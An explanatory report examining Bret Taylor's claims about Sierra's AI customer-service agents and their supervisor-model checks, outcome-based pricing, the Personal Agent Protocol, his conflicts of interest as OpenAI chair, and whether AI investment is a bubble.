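# Bret Taylor's views on AI agents, the AI bubble and the future of software

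## Who is Bret Taylor, and what are his interests in AI?

Bret Taylor is an American software engineer and executive who runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, and chairs the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In interviews since 2024, he has argued that every company will need an AI agent just as it needs a website, that AI is a bubble but will still transform the economy, and that programmers are moving from writing code to directing machines that write it. He has long experience in the software business, and he stands to gain if people believe much of what he says about it.

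Taylor began as a product manager at Google, where he co-created Google Maps and once rewrote its browser code in a weekend. He left to found FriendFeed, a social network, sold it to Facebook in 2009 and became Facebook's chief technology officer. Salesforce, a large seller of subscription software for sales departments, bought his next start-up, Quip, and later made him co-chief executive. He also chaired Twitter's board in 2022 and led its takeover negotiations with Elon Musk, as Robison (2024) recounts in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*.

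While Taylor worked at Google, it moved into a campus built by Silicon Graphics, and while he worked at Facebook, it moved into one built by Sun Microsystems. Both computer makers had declined. In Masters of Scale's *Your business can't wait until AI is perfect*, an interview from about 2024, he said this taught him how short-lived big technology companies can be. He now often draws on that lesson when he talks about software firms.

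His knowledge of AI is more recent. Within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, he announced that he was leaving Salesforce. He later told the journalist Alex Heath that shortly before then he could not have defined a large language model. Heath (2025) also reports, in *Sierra CEO Bret Taylor on why the AI bubble feels like the dotcom boom*, that Taylor and Clay Bavor, a friend from his early Google days who still worked there, agreed over lunch to start a company without knowing what it would make. They founded Sierra in March 2023 and launched it publicly in February 2024.

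In between, in November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Taylor told the podcast Cheeky Pint that he was the person both the board and Altman would accept as mediator, and that he agreed to be chairman temporarily. *Stop focusing on the AI drama* (Jones, 2024) reports that in March 2024 he still called the post temporary and said he would stay until OpenAI reached a "stable state".

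Taylor was still at OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, named him as chair of its own board and of the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit arm. He was also still leading Sierra in late November, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What Sierra sells

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that can converse, write code and reason through problems. It writes by computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until those predictions are good, and further training makes the answers more useful. Because the model composes its answers rather than looking them up in a database, it sometimes states falsehoods fluently, which is called hallucination.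 Taylor said on Masters of Scale that his own relatives struggled to understand this because, after thirty years of computing, they expected machines to follow rules.

An AI agent is software built on such models that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions. The agent's program gives the model a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and gives the model the result as new text. This repeats until the agent completes the task or hands it to a person.

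The agent also needs a definition of when it is finished. Early on, Taylor and Bavor had a Sierra agent exchange messages with a second AI system that played the customer, and went to lunch. Jones reports that they came back to about 2,000 messages in which the two systems thanked each other, because neither had a goal that required it to stop.

Sierra's product is the company agent, a single AI agent that deals with a company's customers by phone, chat or app under the company's own brand. Taylor said on Cheeky Pint that a car insurer's agent typically starts by handling calls from drivers who have had a minor collision. The agent answers without putting the driver in a queue, and speech recognition turns the driver's words into text. A surprising amount of the engineering goes into this step. Taylor told Heath that missing an "and" does no harm but getting an account number wrong does,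 and that a car horn often makes an AI agent stop talking because the software mistakes it for an interruption.

The text then goes to the language models, together with what Sierra calls goals and guardrails. The insurer might set the goal of opening a claim, forbid any promise about the payout and leave the order of the steps open. The agent fetches the driver's policy from the insurer's systems, asks for any missing information and files the claim. A second model, the supervisor, checks the first one's reasoning as it works. If the first model has answered a question about cover without looking up the policy, the supervisor sends the answer back with notes and the first model tries again. One reply can take more than twenty runs of different models. The insurer pays Sierra a fee agreed in advance if the agent settles the matter alone, and nothing if a person has to take over.

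In Taylor's example, if the first model is right 90% of the time and the supervisor catches 90% of its errors, only 1% of the answers (0.1 × 0.1) are still wrong, so accuracy is 99%. He called this a little simplistic. The calculation holds only if the supervisor does as well on the first model's mistakes as it does in general, and models trained on much the same text may well fail on the same hard cases. If the supervisor caught only half of the errors, accuracy would be 95%, with five times as many wrong answers as in Taylor's example.

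Sierra is an applied AI company, meaning one that builds products for a particular job on top of models mostly made by others. It adjusts and combines models from OpenAI and others rather than training language models from scratch. Its product range has widened since 2024. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a post that Taylor and Bavor signed, lists originating loans, paying insurance claims and keeping subscribers from cancelling among the agents' jobs. It also describes Ghostwriter, an AI tool that builds and tests the agents.

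### Where his interests lie

Sierra earns more if companies believe they need an AI agent and should buy one instead of building it, and Taylor gains too as its co-founder. OpenAI spends enormous sums pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and it needs investors who think this will be profitable. Their confidence matters more as a share listing comes closer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as soon as 2027.

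As chair of the Foundation, Taylor has a formal duty to its mission, that AGI should benefit humanity, and he has said he takes this seriously. But he also chairs the for-profit's board, and the two boards have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded the company a year after its October 2025 restructuring, calls this a structural conflict of interest and counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who are not also on the for-profit's board. Its criticism is of the arrangement more than of Taylor personally.

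When Sierra launched, Robison asked Taylor about the overlap between his roles there and at OpenAI. Taylor said he saw no inherent conflict because his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations; Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and several other model makers; and Sierra was making a product for businesses, not AGI. He promised to recuse himself from decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Robison pointed out that the investor Reid Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid even the appearance of a conflict with his other AI investments.

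Taylor's point about governance is fair, but boards approve strategy, including which markets to enter. Being a customer is an odd defence, since a customer has a direct interest in its supplier's prices and terms. The third reason was probably the strongest in February 2024, but it has weakened the most since. By June 2026 OpenAI was rebuilding its business strategy around custom models and agents for large companies, as Haranas (2026) describes in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. That does not make it a direct rival in customer service, but the "potential for overlap" is much larger than it was. Taylor's promise, as he gave it, also leaves him to judge when it applies.

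In July 2026 Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both OpenAI boards, and Taylor publicly welcomed the appointment. Sierra's November post names BNY as a customer, so OpenAI's chair sells software to a fellow director's company. Large banks buy from many suppliers, and this relationship doesn't imply anything improper.

### Which statements suit him

Many of Taylor's best-known claims align with these interests. He told a Fortune dinner in March 2024 that every company would need its own AI agent, a month after he began selling them. He told Heath that businesses wanting better customer service should buy Sierra. In July 2026 he predicted that within twelve months corporate technology departments would focus on paying for results, which is how Sierra already charges. Chang (2026) reported this forecast in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to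 outcomes*, a headline that identifies Taylor by his OpenAI role and does not mention Sierra.

Taylor's account of the market for models suits both OpenAI and Sierra. According to the summary of a 2025 interview, Farnam Street's *Bret Taylor*, he expects a few companies with huge budgets to build the underlying models and everyone else to rent them. OpenAI is one of the companies building models to rent out, and Sierra has built its business on renting them.

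The two interests sometimes conflict, and Taylor's remarks are more informative when they do. Sierra benefits when models are cheap and interchangeable, while OpenAI benefits when the newest one is worth a premium. Taylor described himself to Heath as an OpenAI "homer", a fan of the home team, and disputed that progress was slowing. But in the same conversation he spoke more like a buyer of models, comparing them to databases, which engineers choose by speed, price and quality, and saying that models were already good enough for many tasks.

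Calling AI a bubble was less against Taylor's interest than it seems. In September 2025, the same week that Sierra raised money at a valuation of $10 billion, Heath asked him whether he agreed with Altman that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money, and Taylor said "absolutely". Altman had already made the admission, so Taylor was not the first to do so. Taylor also compared AI to the internet boom, in which Pets.com failed and Amazon became one of the largest companies in the world, and a founder with paying customers can hope that his company will be like Amazon. When he and Bavor announced Sierra's new funding in November 2026, they mentioned the fear of a bubble only to answer that Sierra's experience "tells a different story".

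Other admissions went further against his interests. On Cheeky Pint, Taylor said that Sierra's Cantonese speech system, a strong selling point, would certainly be a commodity within three years, and that the company plans to throw out much of the code it writes. Asked whether Sierra was a bet against AGI, he first said he did not know. He also doubted that even superintelligence, AI more intelligent than people, would do much for a local flower shop. None of this helps sell shares in either company, which makes it more credible.

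### The interviews

Most of his views come from podcasts and stage conversations. The main ones are:

- **October 2024, 20VC:** Harry Stebbings, a venture capitalist, on his own podcast about start-ups and investing.
- **April 2025, The Knowledge Project:** Shane Parrish, on a long-form podcast that covered Taylor's career as well as AI.
- **August 2025, Acquired:** Ben Gilbert and David Rosenthal, whose podcast tells the histories of companies.
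- **September 2025, Decoder:** Alex Heath, guest host of The Verge's podcast, at a live event in San Francisco that the consulting firm AlixPartners hosted.
- **January 2026, CNBC:** a television interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos.
- **Early 2026, Cheeky Pint:** John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, over Guinness, with an advertisement for Stripe's conference in the middle.

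Taylor's interviewers and audiences are generally friendly. He remarked during the Decoder event that there were venture capitalists in the room, and Hoffman opened the Masters of Scale interview by disclosing that he was a friend and an investor in Sierra. Some hosts do press him. Heath asked twice whether Sierra's agents really refinanced a home with no human involved, and Collison kept returning to why office work outside programming showed so little gain from AI. But none of the interviewers had Sierra's records to check his claims against. Taylor told Heath that Sierra had "basically a 100 percent success rate" in taking customers from a trial to live use, and the interview ended without a question about how Sierra calculated that rate.

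Talk of this kind is good evidence of what Taylor thinks, partly because it is unscripted. He reasons aloud, hedges, and often adds that he may be wrong. It is also decent evidence of how Sierra's product works, because he knows the product first-hand. Figures about the company's own success need independent support, ideally from a customer with no stake in the answer. Events have begun to test some of his forecasts, and the rest are only as credible as the reasons he gives for them.

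In May 2026 Taylor also testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the other side could question him. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he took the stand after Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI's former chief scientist. According to Hairsine, reporting for Deutsche Welle, Taylor described a formal takeover offer that OpenAI received in February 2025 from a group led by Musk's company xAI. He said the offer surprised him because for-profit investors were trying to buy the nonprofit while Musk was suing in its defence.

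## Will a company's AI agent matter as much as its website?

Taylor has compared a company's AI agent to its website since he began selling agents, but his claim has become stronger. In March 2024, as Jones reported, he said that companies had first needed websites, then social media pages, and that each would now need its own AI agent. That could be true even if the agent handled only a small part of a company's dealings with its customers.

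A year later, at a spring 2025 event recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Taylor predicted that the "vast majority of digital interactions" would happen through an agent within five years, or by about 2030. He later said on CNBC that a company's agent would matter more than its website in "a handful of years".

He qualified this in early 2026, pointing out on Cheeky Pint that the world still has about two billion PCs, even though people now send much of their email from phones. New interfaces add to the old ones and reduce their share, so he doesn't expect websites to disappear. He still expects the agent to become the main digital interface for most businesses.

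The share of digital interactions that agents handle depends heavily on what counts as digital. Taylor includes phone calls, now that software can answer them, which raises the agents' share even if no one stops using websites. But most companies get far more page views than calls, so agents would handle the vast majority of interactions only if people who now browse started talking to them or sent software to browse instead. Taylor remarked that nobody can talk to TikTok, because it is visual, and much shopping is visual too.

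"Every company" also goes beyond the evidence so far. More than half of Sierra's customers have over $1 billion in revenue, and about a third have over $10 billion. Companies of that size run large call centres, where the economic case for an agent is strongest.

### What a conversation costs

Taylor told Heath that answering a call costs between $10 and $20 in labour and technology, and that most consumer brands earn less than that from an average customer. This is why so many hide their phone numbers. He expects language models to cut the cost to 10 or 20 cents.

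If each call costs $10, a company with 100 million customers and a $10 million service budget can answer a million calls a year, or one for every hundred customers. At 10 cents each, the same budget pays for 100 million conversations, or one for every customer. That would give the company a different relationship with its customers, and Taylor is right that this matters more than the saving.

The hundredfold cut applies only to conversations that the agent finishes, however. Suppose that the agent takes every call first, at 10 cents, and passes the ones it cannot settle to staff at $10 each. The staff soon account for nearly all of the bill:

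| How the company handles calls | Average cost per call | Calls for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | $10.00 | 1 million |
| The agent settles everything | $0.10 | 100 million |
| The agent settles 90% | $1.10 | 9.1 million |
| The agent settles 80% | $2.10 | 4.8 million |
| The agent settles 70% | $3.10 | 3.2 million |
| The agent settles 80%, for a fee of $1 each | $2.80 | 3.6 million |

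Even a free agent that settled 80% of calls could not bring the average cost per call below $2. Taylor also says that the cases still reaching staff are harder and take longer, which would raise the average. A three- to ninefold gain is very large for business software, but it will not let a company talk to everyone.

The last row of the table separates cost from price. Running the conversation might cost 10 cents, while Sierra's customers pay a fee they have negotiated with Sierra. The rival agent Fin launched in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved case. The difference between 10 cents and a dollar has to cover the vendor's engineers, salespeople and profit. Salesforce is now buying Fin, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

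Taylor expects competition to shrink that difference. At the Sequoia Capital event, he said buyers now compare an agent's price with the cost of labour, but that in ten years they will compare it with the price of other agents.

### Paying for results

Sierra usually charges only for cases that its agent settles alone, which is a form of outcome-based pricing. Taylor compares this to the commissions that companies pay salespeople because sales can be measured, and suggests paying for software the same way.

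He contrasts it with charging for usage, such as the amount of text a model processes. On Cheeky Pint he argued that a buyer cares what the agent sells, not how much computing it uses. If Sierra's agent wastes computing power, Sierra bears the cost. Sierra also earns nothing until the agent works, so it has a reason to help with installation, a stage at which software vendors, consultants and customers traditionally blame one another.

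Pricing by outcome is difficult when there is no clear result to measure. Collison gave the example of someone browsing for a house, who usually leaves without buying one even when the visit was useful. Taylor agreed that there was not yet a great way to price every type of agent by outcome, and said that a vendor could always charge for usage instead. Budgets can also make outcome pricing difficult. Taylor told the Sequoia audience a story, which he said might not be true, that LinkedIn had to sell its recruiting product by subscription because personnel departments could not approve a bill that varied.

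The commission analogy also suggests a risk, since salespeople on commission sometimes push customers into things they don't want. In its November 2026 post, Sierra lists "a subscriber saved" among the outcomes it charges for. It therefore earns a fee when someone who might have cancelled stays, which suits the company using the agent but may not suit the subscriber. In ordinary customer service, a caller who gives up in frustration can look much like one whose problem is solved. The company has reason to guard against this, because annoyed customers leave, but much depends on how the contract defines "resolved".

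### Can a second model make the first one reliable?

None of this works if the agent gives wrong answers. Axios' *These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI* (2024) covers Sierra's supervisor models. They are based on an observation by Taylor's co-founder, in Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, that language models are better at detecting their own errors than at avoiding them.

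Taylor calculates that a 90% accurate supervisor raises a 90% accurate agent to 99%, but he leaves out what happens after the supervisor rejects an answer. This makes little difference. If the supervisor also rejects one correct answer in ten, it sends back 18% of answers, and if every retry is a fresh attempt, the final accuracy is still about 98.8%.

A supervisor model helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors they don't share. If they share a fifth of the agent's errors, the final error rate is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 2.8%. If they share half, it is 5.5%, compared with 1% if they share none. The insurer Guardian is giving Sierra's agents about a million calls a year to check dental benefits. At that volume, the difference between 1% and 5.5% is 45,000 wrong answers a year.

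An agent and its supervisor seem likely to share mistakes about famous brands. Taylor said on Cheeky Pint that these brands are harder to serve than obscure ones, because the model was trained on so much text about them that it tends to answer from memory instead of looking up the current policy. A supervisor trained on the same text might accept the same outdated answer. Sierra's supervisor checks that the agent looked up the policy, which is easier than judging the answer itself. That should catch many of the shared errors, but not those where the agent finds the right policy and misreads it.

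### Sierra's results and other evidence

Taylor says that Sierra's customers automate between 70% and 90% of their cases, and that Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, automates 90%. He also describes Ramp as unusually sophisticated and good at dealing with problems before they escalate. That is probably why it is near the top of the range.

The vendor chose these examples, and the percentages are hard to interpret. Most of Sierra's customers start with one channel and a few kinds of request. Taylor did not say whether the 70% to 90% covers all customer requests or only those assigned to the agent. If a company gives its agent a carefully chosen third of its calls and the agent resolves 90% of those, it has automated 30% of all calls.

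Taylor also gave a less flattering example, in which a retailer's customers liked the agent so much that conversations doubled or tripled, and the retailer's costs barely fell. Taylor said the chief executive was delighted to be hearing from customers. If total costs stayed about level, the average cost of a conversation fell by half to two-thirds, which is close to the lower rows of the table above and far from a hundredfold. Some of the extra conversations may have come from people returning with a problem the agent had not solved.

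Outside Sierra, AI customer service agents have a mixed record. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's models was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025, saying a voice bot had reduced calls. It reversed the cuts that August and apologised, after the staff union said calls were rising.

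Customers have been wary too. When the research firm Gartner surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. In a 2025 survey by Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it. That was almost four times the rate for AI in general, though it also means that most users got some benefit.

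These findings predate today's far more capable models, and neither Klarna nor the Australian bank was using Sierra's product. But they show that a company can announce success with an agent and change its mind a year later, which is a good reason to wait before believing a vendor's early figures.

More recent evidence comes from sales. Sierra's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing business, rose from about $165 million in early 2026 to over $400 million in November. Because Sierra charges by result, that growth suggests its agents are resolving many more cases, or at least that customers expect them to. Revenue doesn't measure how many callers were satisfied, though. Guardian's contract won't settle the question soon either, because Guardian has disclosed no targets or financial terms.

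### If every company has an agent

Even if AI agents work well, any company can buy one, so having one may not make a company more successful. Taylor accepts this. He said on Cheeky Pint that agents are "an imperative, not a competitive advantage", and that the same was true of websites in 1994. A bank that launched a website did not stay ahead of other banks for long, but a bank without one would have been in trouble. He does think early adopters have a short period now in which they can take market share.

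After that, he expects competition to force companies to pass on their savings through lower prices or better service. He cites the cash machine, which did not reduce the number of bank branches because banks found more profitable work for branch staff.

The history supports him up to a point. The economist James Bessen found that the average number of tellers in an urban American bank branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. But since about 2010 American banks have closed thousands of branches, as customers moved to banking on computers and phones. A different interface could likewise make the company agent less necessary.

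### When customers send their own agents

A personal agent is an AI agent that acts for a consumer, for example by changing a flight or returning a pair of shoes. If people use one for most errands, they may rarely use a company's own agent. Neely (2026) warns in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a business could become a "fulfilment endpoint". The personal agent would compare offers in seconds and keep the relationship with the customer, and brand and loyalty would count for less.

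Companies have been trying to avoid this by making their services available on the platforms that host personal agents. Walmart built an app inside ChatGPT with its own loyalty scheme and payments, RetailWire reports. Sierra began letting its customers publish their agents to ChatGPT in one click, according to TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's 400-customer surge and publishing AI agents* (2025).

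In October 2026 Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, an open standard for how personal agents deal with companies. According to its website, at present either the company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can.

poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, explains how a visit worked in the first draft:

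1. The personal agent fetches a small file from the company's website, which lists the ways to sign in and connect.
2. It begins as a guest, and can check stock or ask about returns.
3. If the task involves an account, the customer signs in through OAuth, a widely used system for giving a program access without giving it a password.
4. The customer chooses whether the agent may only read the account or also make changes.

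A company decides whether a personal AI agent reaches it through its website, a direct connection to its systems or the company's own agent, as Dina (2026) explains in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*.

Version 1.0 followed in mid-November. 葉 (2026) reports in *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* that shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify now publish the file automatically, and that Turkish Airlines lets personal agents check fares and manage bookings. But PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, looked at three Shopify shops and the financial technology company Mercury on 17 November and found that all four were still publishing files in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use. Payments tied to a customer's approval were still a planned feature.

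Sierra's standard also has a rival in Visa's protocol for agents that shop. Stripe and Shopify joined Visa's protocol before they joined Sierra's, and in June Visa connected its system to ChatGPT. OpenAI, whose board Taylor chairs, was not among the launch partners that Dina named for Sierra's standard.

Poppy gives companies more control over what a personal agent can do once it contacts them. It cannot make the agent contact them or stop it from checking three competitors first, so it addresses only part of Neely's objection. Neely also points out that the announcement included little about who is responsible when a personal agent makes a mistake.

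The protocol also weakens Taylor's original claim in a way he may not have intended, because a company agent is only one of the three routes it offers. Taylor says that agents working for health insurers and hospitals already phone each other and speak English, because the phone network was there and worked, but he doesn't expect this to last. A patient, friendly voice is of little use to software that can query a database directly. Large insurers and banks, with complicated cases and many customers who prefer to call, still have good reasons to run an agent. A small shop may not need its own if other people's agents can use its website and stock list.

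## Is AI investment a bubble, and which software companies will last?

Taylor has called AI a bubble since 2024, but he also says the technology will transform the economy. In October 2024 he told Harry Stebbings on 20VC that the excitement about AI resembled the late 1990s (Tan, *OpenAI's chairman says AI is in a bubble*). On Decoder in September 2025 he said that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief*).

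By then, many executives agreed. The head of Goldman Sachs, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Altman all warned about overinvestment on the same Friday that October, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month, Taylor talked to a Bloomberg reporter at Stanford, where he had been a student during the internet boom, for *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn't Be All Bad* (2025).

Taylor made his most specific forecast in January 2026, when he told CNBC in Davos that "it probably is a bubble" and that he expected a correction and consolidation "over the next few years". Kantrowitz (2026), in *AI Davos*, thought him blunter than Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said only that parts of the industry were probably in a bubble. Axios (2026) reported that everyone in Davos expected the losses to fall on others.

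Taylor has changed his emphasis but has not withdrawn his forecast of a bubble. On 23 November 2026, in a post announcing that investors were buying shares in Sierra, he and Bavor responded to fears of a bubble by saying that the company's experience "tells a different story". Their evidence is that old, heavily regulated companies, such as BNY and Cigna, are adopting AI fastest. Such adoption is compatible with a bubble, since people really did start shopping online during the dot-com bubble in 1999.

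### The dot-com argument

Taylor argues that when a technology clearly presents a large opportunity, investors fund far more companies than the market can support, because nobody knows which will win. Most of these companies fail, but a few become enormous, and other people use what the failed ones built.

His examples come from the internet boom. Webvan, which delivered groceries, went bankrupt in 2001, but Instacart and DoorDash later built healthy businesses on similar ideas. Many companies that laid fibre-optic cable also went bankrupt, but their buyers used the cable. Amazon and Google survived. Taylor told Heath that, given all this, one could argue that the people of 1999 "were kind of right".

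They were right about the internet, but many of them lost their savings. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 77% from its peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002, and did not pass that peak until 2015. Even Amazon's shares fell more than 90% between late 1999 and autumn 2001.

Suppose an investor makes ten equal bets and nine become worthless. The tenth must return ten times its stake for the investor to break even. To match an ordinary return of 8% a year over ten years, it must return about 22 times its stake. To match 15% a year, which is closer to what a risky investment should return, it must return about 40 times its stake.

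Amazon's shares produced such a return, rising nearly 15,000%, or about 150-fold, between October 2000 and September 2025, by Rogelberg's figures. Someone who had put a tenth of their money into Amazon and lost the rest would have ended with 15 times what they started with, a return of about 11% a year. But most sets of ten internet shares did not include Amazon.

A technology can also make society richer without rewarding its investors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Taylor expects something similar with AI customer service agents because he thinks competition will make companies pass on the savings. If AI companies spent $100 billion, created $1 trillion of value and kept 5% of it, their investors would lose half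 their money while everyone else gained $950 billion.

The dot-com comparison is a good argument that AI can survive a crash, but it is little help in deciding whether to buy AI shares. It is also hard to disprove, because some companies fail and others succeed in almost any new industry, and Taylor has not said how large a fall he expects or which companies are overpriced.

### Will the chips be worth anything afterwards?

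Fibre remained unusually useful after the companies that laid it failed. Digging the trench was a large part of the cost, the glass lasts for decades, and engineers could make an old strand carry far more data by replacing the equipment at each end. Global Crossing, once worth $55 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Because the new owner had paid so little, it could make money from a network that had ruined its previous owners.

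AI chips age much faster. Nvidia, the main supplier, releases a better generation every year or two, and older chips, which do less work for the same electricity, eventually aren't worth running. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That November, the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic, and that big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming longer lifespans.

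On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Davos that rents for its chips were rising, even for those two generations old. Kantrowitz said this matched what the leaders of CoreWeave, which rents out such chips, had told him. Both companies profit if people believe it, but rising rents are evidence that old chips are useful, whereas most of the new cable laid in the fibre boom lay unused.

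However, rents during a shortage can't show what the chips would earn after a crash. The buildings and power connections should last longer than the chips, but they make up less of the cost. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. If building stopped for five years, as it did for fibre, much of the equipment bought with that $35 billion would be obsolete by the time demand caught up.

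This would affect Taylor's two companies differently. Sierra rents its models, so a glut of cheap computing would help it, much as cheap fibre helped the internet companies of the 2000s. But OpenAI has promised to pay for much of the computing.

### The warnings of November 2026

By late 2026, much of the money invested in AI was borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls.

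In a "circular" deal, a supplier funds its own customer. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips. Such deals make demand look stronger than it is, and if the customer gets into trouble, the supplier loses both sales and its investment.

Borrowing also makes Taylor's argument less reassuring. When an investment fails, its shareholders lose money, but lenders who aren't repaid may also have to lend less to everyone else. A crash could therefore hurt businesses that never invested in AI.

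In the same month, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, raised $107.3 billion in the largest share listing in history, as Stanciuc notes. Taylor and Bavor cite it as a sign of how fast AI is moving and of "the value it has created". The listing shows that investors want to own AI companies, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, in which buyers pay more for shares than they are worth.

### Is Sierra overpriced?

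Sierra's valuation tripled in just over a year, though its revenue grew faster. The figures below combine its announced valuations with revenue estimates from the research firm Sacra and Asplund's *Sierra vs Decagon*.

| Date | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $10 billion | $100 million | 100 |
| May 2026 | $15.8 billion | $200 million | 79 |
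| November 2026 | $30 billion | just over $400 million | about 75 |

For investors to earn 15% a year for five years, Sierra would have to be worth about $60 billion in 2031. At ten times revenue, a generous valuation for a mature software company, it would need $6 billion in annual revenue, 15 times what it has now. Its revenue would have to grow 72% a year for five years, and faster if Sierra issues new shares. Salesforce took about nine years to grow from $500 million in annual revenue to more than $6 billion.

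Sierra's investors are paying for growth that has yet to happen. Sierra has just quadrupled its revenue in a year, so that growth is possible, but the valuation leaves little room for the price war that Taylor himself expects among agents. In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Sierra's rival Fin for $3.6 billion, less than an eighth of Sierra's valuation.

Sierra's revenue figure is at least more reliable than those of many start-ups. In a Verge column on how AI start-ups count revenue, Taylor explained that Sierra signs contracts of at least twelve months and bills a year in advance, whereas some start-ups multiply one good month by twelve. Because customers pay in advance, the figure partly reflects how much they expect to use the agents. If they need less than they expected, Sierra's revenue will fall when contracts come up for renewal.

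### Who he thinks will profit

Taylor expects the AI market to divide as cloud computing did. In cloud computing, a few giants such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, a second group sells tools for handling data, and many companies sell finished products to particular departments. According to a written summary of the 20VC episode, he thinks the makers of large models will consolidate. He also said a start-up training its own large model was "burning capital", like a company building a data centre before it knew whether anyone wanted its product.

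Taylor sees the biggest opportunity in applied AI, which is Sierra's business. On Cheeky Pint he argued that a finance chief wants suppliers' paperwork processed and has no use for a model alone, and that selling to finance chiefs requires knowing how their departments work, which most model makers don't. He thinks AI could still add trillions of dollars of value if all work on new models stopped, and that a shortage of applied companies is one of the main things holding it back.

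The cloud is a fair precedent, since Amazon and Microsoft never took over all business software. But Microsoft took over much of it, and OpenAI is now pursuing large companies with its own agents. Investors haven't followed Taylor's ranking either. Anthropic raised about 60 times as much in its listing as Sierra did that month. Kantrowitz left Davos thinking nobody knew whether chipmakers, model makers or applied companies would gain most.

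### Build it or buy it?

Taylor dismisses as "BS" the idea that companies will stop buying software and make their own if coding agents make it cheap to write, according to 20VC's *Bret Taylor, CEO and Co-Founder @Sierra* (2024). He compares software to a lawn because somebody has to tend it. A company that wrote its own accounting system would have to fix security holes, pass audits and rewrite the code whenever an accounting standard changed.

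Suppose a system costs $1 million to write and $300,000 a year to maintain, or $4 million over ten years. Making the writing free saves only a quarter of that. This is a good argument against companies building their own software as long as people do the maintenance. If coding agents halve the maintenance cost as well, the total drops to $1.5 million, and building looks much more attractive. The company would still be responsible for mistakes, though, and taking on that responsibility is part of what it pays a vendor for.

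So far companies have behaved mostly as Taylor expects. Collison pointed out that Anthropic, whose models write code, had recently installed Workday's personnel and finance software. Klarna, often cited as a company that replaced its software vendors with AI, dropped Salesforce and built some systems itself. But its chief executive later said it had not replaced its vendors with a language model, and it moved its personnel records to another vendor. Taylor accepts that companies will build more of some kinds of software themselves, particularly the small tools that programmers buy for other programmers.

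The best-known evidence on corporate AI projects is *The GenAI Divide*, a report that researchers at MIT's NANDA project published in July 2025. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. Their main finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

That number is not a failure rate, because most of the 95% had never run a pilot. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into AI tools made for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect. So about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The sample was also small, and the researchers relied largely on people's accounts of their own projects.

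When Heath asked whether the study worried him, Taylor said he did worry about a bubble in business AI, but not because of the study, which he thought "conflated" companies that built their own tools with companies that bought them. The headline does combine the two, but the researchers also reported them separately. Tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built internally.

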